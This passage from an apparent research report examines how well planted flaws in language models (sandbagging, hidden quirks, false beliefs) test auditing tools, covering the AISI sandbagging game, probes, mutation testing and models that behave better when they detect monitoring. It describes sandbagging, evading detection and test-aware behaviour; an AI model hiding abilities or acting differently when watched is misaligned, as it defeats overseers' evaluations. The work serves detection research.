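They then translated this difference into words, or added a multiple of it to the model's activity and read what the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". When they asked the altered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about how to bake a cake.

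An AI agent with this information identified the general theme of 91% of 33 planted models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. Training on many kinds of conversation left few traces or none, so a tool that relies on these traces could do very well on narrowly trained mutants but miss bad behaviour that a model learned during varied training.

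Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every example is about cakes, the model can make slightly better predictions by keeping the idea of cakes active all the time. When they removed the average difference, the models became worse at predicting the cake documents and similar training texts, but two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing in unrelated text weakens the traces. With equal amounts of the two kinds of text, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, in one case much less. Minder and colleagues still recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without removing the flaw. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data indiscriminately, because some of the mixed models they retested became worse at conversation.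 A maker who removes one artefact should therefore repeat the other checks.

#### The same flaw planted in different ways

A weak flaw is harder to find than a strong one, so a fair comparison of planting methods needs flaws of equal strength. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant each of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in the intended situations, usually within 6 percentage points, and very rarely in others.

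Four interpretability tools still gave very different results on different versions of the same quirk. No planting method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret. The most realistic method, which adds the quirk to the data for one of the model's original training stages, often produced the hardest models to interpret. Models that learned a quirk by copying another planted model's answers were usually harder still. All the models were small, with about a billion connections, but the experiment rules out the simplest explanation for such differences, which is that some planting methods install a stronger quirk.

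Sandbagging shows the same dependence. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, used four methods to make three language models hold back on science questions: prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and circuit breaking, which retrains a model's internal activity over many layers. They then tried to restore the hidden ability by editing the activity at a single layer. The edit worked in 28 of 33 runs with the first three methods, typically recovering 96% of the lost accuracy, but failed at every layer with circuit breaking. A tester who had used only the first three methods would have reported an 85% success rate and missed this failure.

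### The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise

Every model in AuditBench has a flaw, and the evaluator's task is to identify it. In practice, an evaluator must first decide whether a model has a flaw at all, so a test also needs models without one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran with the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two that were sandbagging and three benign decoys. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

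#### Conditions for the models

Each sandbagging model had a password that unlocked its full ability. The password was not allowed to contain any help with the questions. With the password, the model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant (p < 0.05) on 100 questions. This difference is the witness, which shows that the model still has the ability.

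The researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the password changed the result, so a gain of 10 points is not always significant. If the model got 12 questions right only with the password and 2 right only without it, the gain is 10 points and p is about 0.01. If the counts were 20 and 10, the gain would be the same, but p would be about 0.10 and the model would not qualify.

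Each benign decoy had to score within 5 points of the model it came from. Without this limit, nobody could be sure that a decoy was innocent, because there is no reliable way to show that a model has lost an ability rather than hiding it. The red team had to drop some tests because fine-tuning had lowered two decoys' scores on hacking challenges by around 10 points.

The decoys also had features that might look suspicious. One overused double negatives, one sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning, and the third was a small model padded with layers that do nothing, so it looked much larger. These decoys serve as controls, penalising a blue team that treats any strange behaviour as a sign of sandbagging.

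#### What the blue team found

In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second it had 80 more and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
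| Maple | Benign, with changes of language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded small model | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |

In phase one, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three decoys, and the only model it cleared was a sandbagger. In phase two, it classified two correctly. Some of the methods failed on models trained to resist detection.

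Five models are too few to show that the methods were worse than guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time. The rules may also have exaggerated the blue team's confidence, since to win it had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say the exercise can't provide detection rates.

The blue team had done better in an earlier, easier trial game. It caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other, and raised no false alarms on three benign models. Those benign models had no unusual behaviour, so a tester who ran only this trial would have thought false alarms were rare.

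#### Training on one correct demonstration

The most useful method in phase two was training the suspect model on a single correct solution. The blue team took a stronger model's solution to one task from a test, trained the suspect on it repeatedly, and then ran the whole test again. This fully restored Cedar's performance. The blue team had no time to try the method on hacking challenges, but the researchers did later, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

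One training example can be enough because a sandbagging model can already solve the problems. The training only has to overturn a learned rule about when to solve them.

But a benign model can also perform below its best, because it may have the knowledge and still set out its reasoning badly or misuse a tool. A worked example can correct that too. After the same training, Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The small model that the blue team knew to be benign also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models improved greatly, often to near 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

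The size of the gain was also an unreliable guide. Oak's password had raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from training did not come from ability it had been hiding. The blue team also tested each model at several stages of the training and kept the best result, which tends to inflate every model's gain because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high.

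The method is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why its score went up, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training before evaluations. But training Oak on other kinds of task did not restore its hacking ability, so the evaluator needs a correct solution to the right kind of task, and for open-ended research there may be none. Full ability might also be harder to restore in a model that held back by its own choice than in a password-locked one.

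### Honest models as controls

The add-on that makes models describe their flaws seemed to detect what the blue team had missed. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to Cedar and Oak, 33.0% of the responses described the model as sandbagging in some form, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that were not sandbagging. This is promising, but the comparison models all had other planted flaws, and none was a model with odd habits but no planted flaw. The exercise's own decoys could not be used for that comparison, because the add-on works only with Llama 3.3 70B and the decoys were built from other models.

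A stricter control is a matched honest model, which receives the same kind of training as the planted model but without the flaw. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used such models to test probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe trained to tell a sandbagging model from the original looked almost perfect. But it also flagged about 99% of the examples from the honest models, which revealed that the probe had learned to detect fine-tuning.

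The researchers then trained probes to tell sandbagging models from their honest counterparts. They trained each probe on models from four training runs and tested it on models from a fifth, allowing at most 10% false alarms. They had required the probes to pass on four of the five held-out runs, but the probes passed on one. When the researchers used three kinds of honest model instead of one, the probes passed on two. These were small language models, but the same control would be worth running on any probe that a developer plans to rely on.

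Another option is to use many unaltered models. The detector in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looks for patterns of answers that don't fit a model's overall score. Its threshold came from 171 unaltered models, of which it flags 10%. At that threshold, it flagged 10 of 11 runs in which a model sandbagged on selected questions, but only 2 of 11 in which it sandbagged on all of them. If the detector doesn't flag a model, the odds of selective sandbagging therefore fall to about a tenth of what they were, while the odds of uniform sandbagging fall only to 0.91 times what they were.

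## How well planted faults stand in for real ones

Most of the detection rates in this report come from faults that researchers planted, but developers need to know how well their tools will detect real ones. Software testers have justified generalizing from planted faults to real faults by assuming that programmers write nearly correct code (the competent-programmer hypothesis) and that tests which catch simple faults also catch complex ones (the coupling effect).

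Testers need the coupling effect because real faults are often larger than a mutation such as a changed plus sign. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, point out that mutants look little like real faults, which often affect several lines. Mutants can therefore stand in for real faults only if the same tests catch both.

The competent-programmer hypothesis applies to some faults in trained models, because people make slips when they write training code and assemble data, such as the wrongly ended training examples in AuditBench. The hypothesis applies much less well to a misaligned aim. If developers reward a model for answers that users like and it learns to flatter them, the code may contain no slips. The developers chose the wrong thing to reward, and nobody has a correct set of weights that differs from the flawed set by only a small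 edit.

For a trained model, the coupling effect would mean that a tool able to catch simple planted habits, such as favouring Italian food, would also catch a hidden aim that a model acquired over months of varied training. A complex fault in a program can be a combination of simple ones, but a hidden aim isn't obviously a combination of simple habits. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, also warn that the classical hypotheses of mutation testing don't carry over directly to networks, whose behaviour varies from one training run to the next. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the coupling effect holds for trained models.

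### Mutants and real faults in ordinary software

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and made about 230,000 mutants of the corrected code. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes the fault. They counted the fault as coupled to the mutants if adding that test killed at least one more mutant, which happened for 73% of the faults.

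Part of that figure comes from code coverage. A test that runs new code tends to kill mutants there, whatever its purpose. Among the tests that reached new code, 94% killed additional mutants, compared with 59% of those that did not.

For the other 95 faults, no test that exposed the fault killed any additional mutant. Just and colleagues examined these by hand and concluded that 25 needed a stronger version of an existing mutation operator and 7 needed a new operator. In one case, a programmer had called the wrong one of two similar functions, so the code searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. The researchers could not think of a suitable operator for the remaining 63 faults, about a sixth of the total, so a test suite could kill every standard mutant and still miss faults like these.

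#### The effect of test-suite size

Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that a larger suite will do better on both measures simply because it contains more tests. They drew thousands of test suites for each of 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

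The correlation is weak partly because fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real fault. Half of the faults had at least one very similar mutant, but the score also counts many irrelevant ones.

A very high mutation score was still useful. The 10% of suites with the highest scores detected 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults significantly more often than random suites of the same size. For those faults, detection improved by an average of 11% in Java and 46% in C.

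Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, dispute correcting for the size of the test set. Killing more mutants normally takes more tests, so they consider it unrealistic to hold the number of tests fixed. Whether to correct for size depends partly on the decision being made. An auditing agent allowed 100 guesses will find more planted flaws than one allowed ten, and probably more real ones too. A developer deciding whether to pay for the extra guesses can count the whole improvement, but someone comparing two tools should give both the same number of guesses.

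#### Stricter definitions and newer mutants

The result depends considerably on how strictly coupling is defined. Gay and Salahirad called a mutant strongly coupled to a real fault only if exactly the same tests failed on both, for the same reasons. They made 32,002 mutants of the lines that developers had changed to fix 144 faults. Only 9.9% of the mutants met this standard, and about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

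Language models can write mutants that look more like real mistakes. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SMART, a method that retrieves similar bugs from a collection of 130,000 and shows them to a language model, which then mutates one small piece of code at a time. The researchers also trained most of the models on mutants known to couple with real bugs. They compared SMART with two earlier methods on 1,991 Java bugs.

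| Method | Mutants coupled with the real bug | Bug-revealing tests that killed at least one mutant |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 54.9% | 92.6% |
| LLMut | 53.1% | 57.9% |
| LLMorpheus | 52.2% | 32.0% |

Here a mutant counts as coupled to a bug if at least one test that reveals the bug also kills the mutant. By this loose standard, SMART's individual mutants were hardly more realistic than the others, but as a set they covered far more of the bugs.

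SMART usually produced more mutants, but that explains only part of this advantage. With the largest open model, SMART and LLMut each produced about 23,000 mutants of code from real software projects, and the figures in the last column were still 93% for SMART and 78% for LLMut. Mutating the code piece by piece probably helped by spreading the mutants out. SMART's coupling rate was only about 40% on those projects, compared with about 70% on short programs from coding contests. Results on simple programs may therefore be a poor guide to results on complicated ones.

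### Faults in neural networks

Real deep-learning faults are hard to collect. Ahmed and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers could reproduce only 3.5% of the relevant problems reported on GitHub. Ahmed's team assembled 86 reproducible faults, some in training data and some in training code, each with a corrected version. They compared these faults with mutants that DeepCrime created before training and mutants made by editing a model's weights after training.

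Because networks vary from run to run, the researchers trained five copies of each version. For every test input, they recorded the share of copies in which the fault turned a right answer into a wrong one. These invented figures show how they compared a mutant with a real fault:

| Test input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
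| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Coupling strength is the sum of the smaller values divided by the mutant's total, or 0.8 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.67. It measures how far the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Overlap is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones, or 0.8 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 0.33. Overlap is lower here because, unlike coupling strength, it counts input C, which always exposes the real fault and never the mutant.

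Mutants made before training were more realistic on both measures. Most of DeepCrime's operators had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, while the best weight-editing operator reached about 0.5. Mutants made before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, counting ties in their favour. But their median overlap with the real faults was only about 0.15 to 0.25, so even these mutants differed greatly from those faults.

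Some of the agreement may be unrelated to the faults. An unaltered network retrained with a new seed will also get some borderline inputs wrong, and those inputs are likely to expose both mutants and real faults. Coupling was also weaker for faults in training data than for faults in training code. This is discouraging for safety, where the main worry is what a model learns from its data and rewards. However, these networks were ordinary classifiers without hidden goals.

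### Estimating how many faults remain

Error seeding, which Harlan Mills proposed in 1972, uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones a program contains. If a tool finds the same share of both kinds, then

real faults in all = real faults found × planted faults ÷ planted faults found.

If a tool finds 40 of 50 planted faults and 12 real ones, the estimated total of real faults is 12 × 50 ÷ 40 = 15, which leaves three to find.

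Now suppose real faults are only half as easy to find as planted ones. The tool's detection rate for them is 40% instead of 80%, so the estimated total is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30, which leaves 18 to find instead of 3. The tool's results would be the same in either case. Planting more faults would give a more precise detection rate for planted faults (40 out of 50 is compatible with anything from 66% to 90%), but it would not show how much harder the real ones are to find.

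In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review hardware designs written as code. Each model reviewed two versions of 42 designs, one with a real bug, usually made by another language model, and one with a planted mutation. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the mutation in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that mutations are easier to spot because each changes one visible symbol, whereas a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right.

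The detection rates, 98.2% for mutants and 94.4% for real bugs, lead to very different estimates of how many bugs remain. If reviewers had found 100 real bugs, about two would be left at the mutant rate and about six at the real-bug rate. The gap may be smaller for the best reviewers, since one older model, Llama 3.3 70B, made about half of the misses on the full benchmark. Still, 10 of the 12 models missed more real bugs than mutants.

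Real faults also need a concrete example showing that they cause a failure. Six of the supposed bugs in an early version of the benchmark turned out to be harmless differences that the simulator had handled incorrectly. They accounted for half of the missed bugs until Mahmud removed them.

The bias can also go the other way. Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while mutants from standard operators were similar to real faults. Someone who plants unusually subtle faults will therefore overestimate how many real ones remain. Since nobody has measured how much easier or harder planted flaws are to find than real hidden flaws in language models, an evaluator who uses error seeding should give estimates for several assumptions about this difference. In the example above, the estimated total is 15 if real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones,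 30 if they are half as easy, and 60 if they are a quarter as easy.

### Planted models and misalignment that nobody planted

Models with planted flaws are particularly useful for rejecting a method, because the flaws are known. If an auditor can't find a flaw that someone deliberately trained into an otherwise undamaged model, there is little reason to expect the auditor to find a subtler one.

A tool's success at finding planted flaws is harder to interpret than its failure. Researchers who plant a flaw need to show that it is there, so they choose flaws they can trigger. The most worrying natural flaws are those nobody has managed to trigger, so a method that prompts a model until it misbehaves will look better on planted models than it should. The narrow training used to plant a flaw can also leave traces that reveal it. Many planted models are also small or old, which makes them poor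 at the kind of reasoning that would help a capable model hide its aims.

A tester can check whether a tool that reads a model's internal activity depends on obvious misbehaviour. The tester saves every input the tool gives the model with the planted fault, and the model's answers, then does the same for an unaltered model. The tester then has a language model guess from the answers alone which model produced them. If its guesses are no better than chance, the tool must have used something inside the model with the planted fault. That result is more likely to carry over to a model that behaves well when observed.

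#### Whether diversity can replace realism

A tester who can't make one fully realistic planted model can make many that are unrealistic in different ways. Some could get their aim from a prompt, and others from direct training on the bad behaviour. Others could be trained on documents that change what they believe about the world, such as that people are using AI recklessly in war, so that the bad behaviour follows from the belief. The planted motives can also vary, from pleasing the user to serving a foreign government. A tool that works on all of these models can't be relying on a quirk of one planting method.

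Vaccine trials rely on similar reasoning. A vaccine that works in thousands of different people will probably work in the next patient too, even though no participant is an exact copy of that patient.

The weak point in this comparison is that trial participants come from the population that will receive the vaccine, while planted models do not come from the population of naturally misaligned models. Planted models may all share something that natural cases lack. Suppose a detector relies on a trace that any late fine-tuning leaves behind. It could catch 300 of 300 planted models, which would imply a miss rate of at most about 1% on models of that kind, and still miss every model whose flaw arose earlier in training. Testing it on 300 more models planted the same way would not expose the problem.

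Diversity among planted models therefore helps against peculiarities that vary from one model to another, but not against those they all share. It is still well worth having, because Szablewski and colleagues got very different results from the same quirk planted in seven ways. A test with only one planting method could therefore make a tool look better or worse than it is.

The best addition to a varied set would be flaws that nobody planted. AuditBench's imaginary user replies were one such flaw, and policies that learned to exploit a reward model provide others. Researchers could collect many of these and check whether the tools that do best on planted flaws also do best on unplanted ones, as Just and colleagues did for mutants and real bugs. The collection would still leave out flaws that everyone has missed. The 357 Java faults had the same limitation, because developers had found each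 one and could reproduce it with a test.

Until someone runs that comparison on a large scale, a success rate on models with planted faults is reasonable evidence for choosing between auditing methods, but weak evidence about how often a method would detect natural misalignment.

### A tool that is consistently wrong

Metamorphic relations compare a tool's outputs with one another, so a tool can satisfy all of them and still be wrong. Suppose the true risk of a text is g, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a harm classifier reports g². Equally risky texts get equal scores, and riskier texts get higher scores, so the classifier passes every invariance relation and every relation that only requires the score to rise. But a text with a true risk of 0.6 gets a score of 0.36, so a developer who blocks everything above 0.5 will let it through.

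A few cases with known answers can catch errors of scale. Expert ratings of a few dozen texts near the threshold would be enough to show that the classifier's scores are too low. Planted faults of known severity serve the same purpose. Some relations that contain a fixed number can also catch these errors. For example, the requirement that the squares of sine and cosine sum to 1 exposed the routine that doubled every sine.

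A classifier might measure the wrong quality. If it responds to technical vocabulary, adding instructions for making a weapon will usually raise its score, so it will usually pass a test that
 checks for this. The tester then also needs cases that are technical but harmless, such as a chemistry lecture, and cases that are dangerous but plainly worded, such as a recipe for a poison in everyday language. Testers will write such cases only if they suspect that the classifier responds to vocabulary, so people who did not build it should help write them.

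### Tools tuned to known mutants

A mutation score stops being a fair estimate once developers use the same mutants to improve the tool. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) describes a method that does this deliberately. One language model writes tests for a program, and a second sees the exact change in each surviving mutant and writes tests to kill those mutants. In an experiment on four programs, the second model's tests killed an average of 78% of the survivors when both models came from the same provider.

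This is a sensible way to improve tests, but the 78% counts only mutants that the model had seen, so it doesn't show how many unfamiliar faults the new tests would catch. The same problem arises when a team keeps adjusting an auditing tool until it does well on AuditBench.

The remedy is to hold back whole kinds of mutant, because a random half, like the one Du and colleagues used, contains the same kinds of fault as the rest. SMART's developers similarly kept entire software projects out of the training data and used them for evaluation. If a tool catches 95% of the kinds of mutant its developers used and 60% of the kinds they had never seen, 60% is the better guide to how well it will catch new kinds of fault.

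Held-back mutants also lose value with repeated use. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a tool on the same 50 mutants, and every version has a true detection rate of 70%. If the results were independent, the best version would score about 80% by luck alone. For the final test, someone outside the team should make new mutants with operators the team has not seen.

### Models that recognise a test

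A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. For example, the safety lab Apollo Research found GPT-5 output that described the model's situation as a classic trap. This is mainly a problem for evaluations and audits, which depend on the tested model's behaviour. Ordinary reward models only return a score, so they have no opportunity to reason about the test.

Testers can turn the problem into a metamorphic relation, in which a statement about monitoring should not change how often a model misbehaves. The quantity to measure is

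gap = misbehaviour rate when unmonitored − misbehaviour rate when monitored.

If a model misbehaves in 30 of 100 runs when told nobody is watching, and in 5 of 100 when told its developers are watching, the gap is 25 percentage points. Any extra sentence might change a model's behaviour, so the test needs a matched control, such as a sentence of similar length about the weather. The model's written reasoning can provide further evidence if it mentions monitoring as a reason to behave.

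A gap of zero is less informative, because a model that recognizes the test may behave well in both versions, including the one that promises privacy. Taking cases from real use makes the test harder to recognize, because the model handles the same kind of material every day. Some methods also depend less on the model's cooperation. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise, training on a single correct solution restored ability that the models had been hiding.

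Researchers can also build models that behave well whenever they detect a test, and require an auditing method to catch them. The cue that signals a test is usually crude, often a line saying that someone is monitoring the conversation. A capable model could rely on much subtler signs, such as company emails that are all suspiciously relevant to the task. Testers should therefore make the cue gradually less obvious and record when the auditing method stops working.
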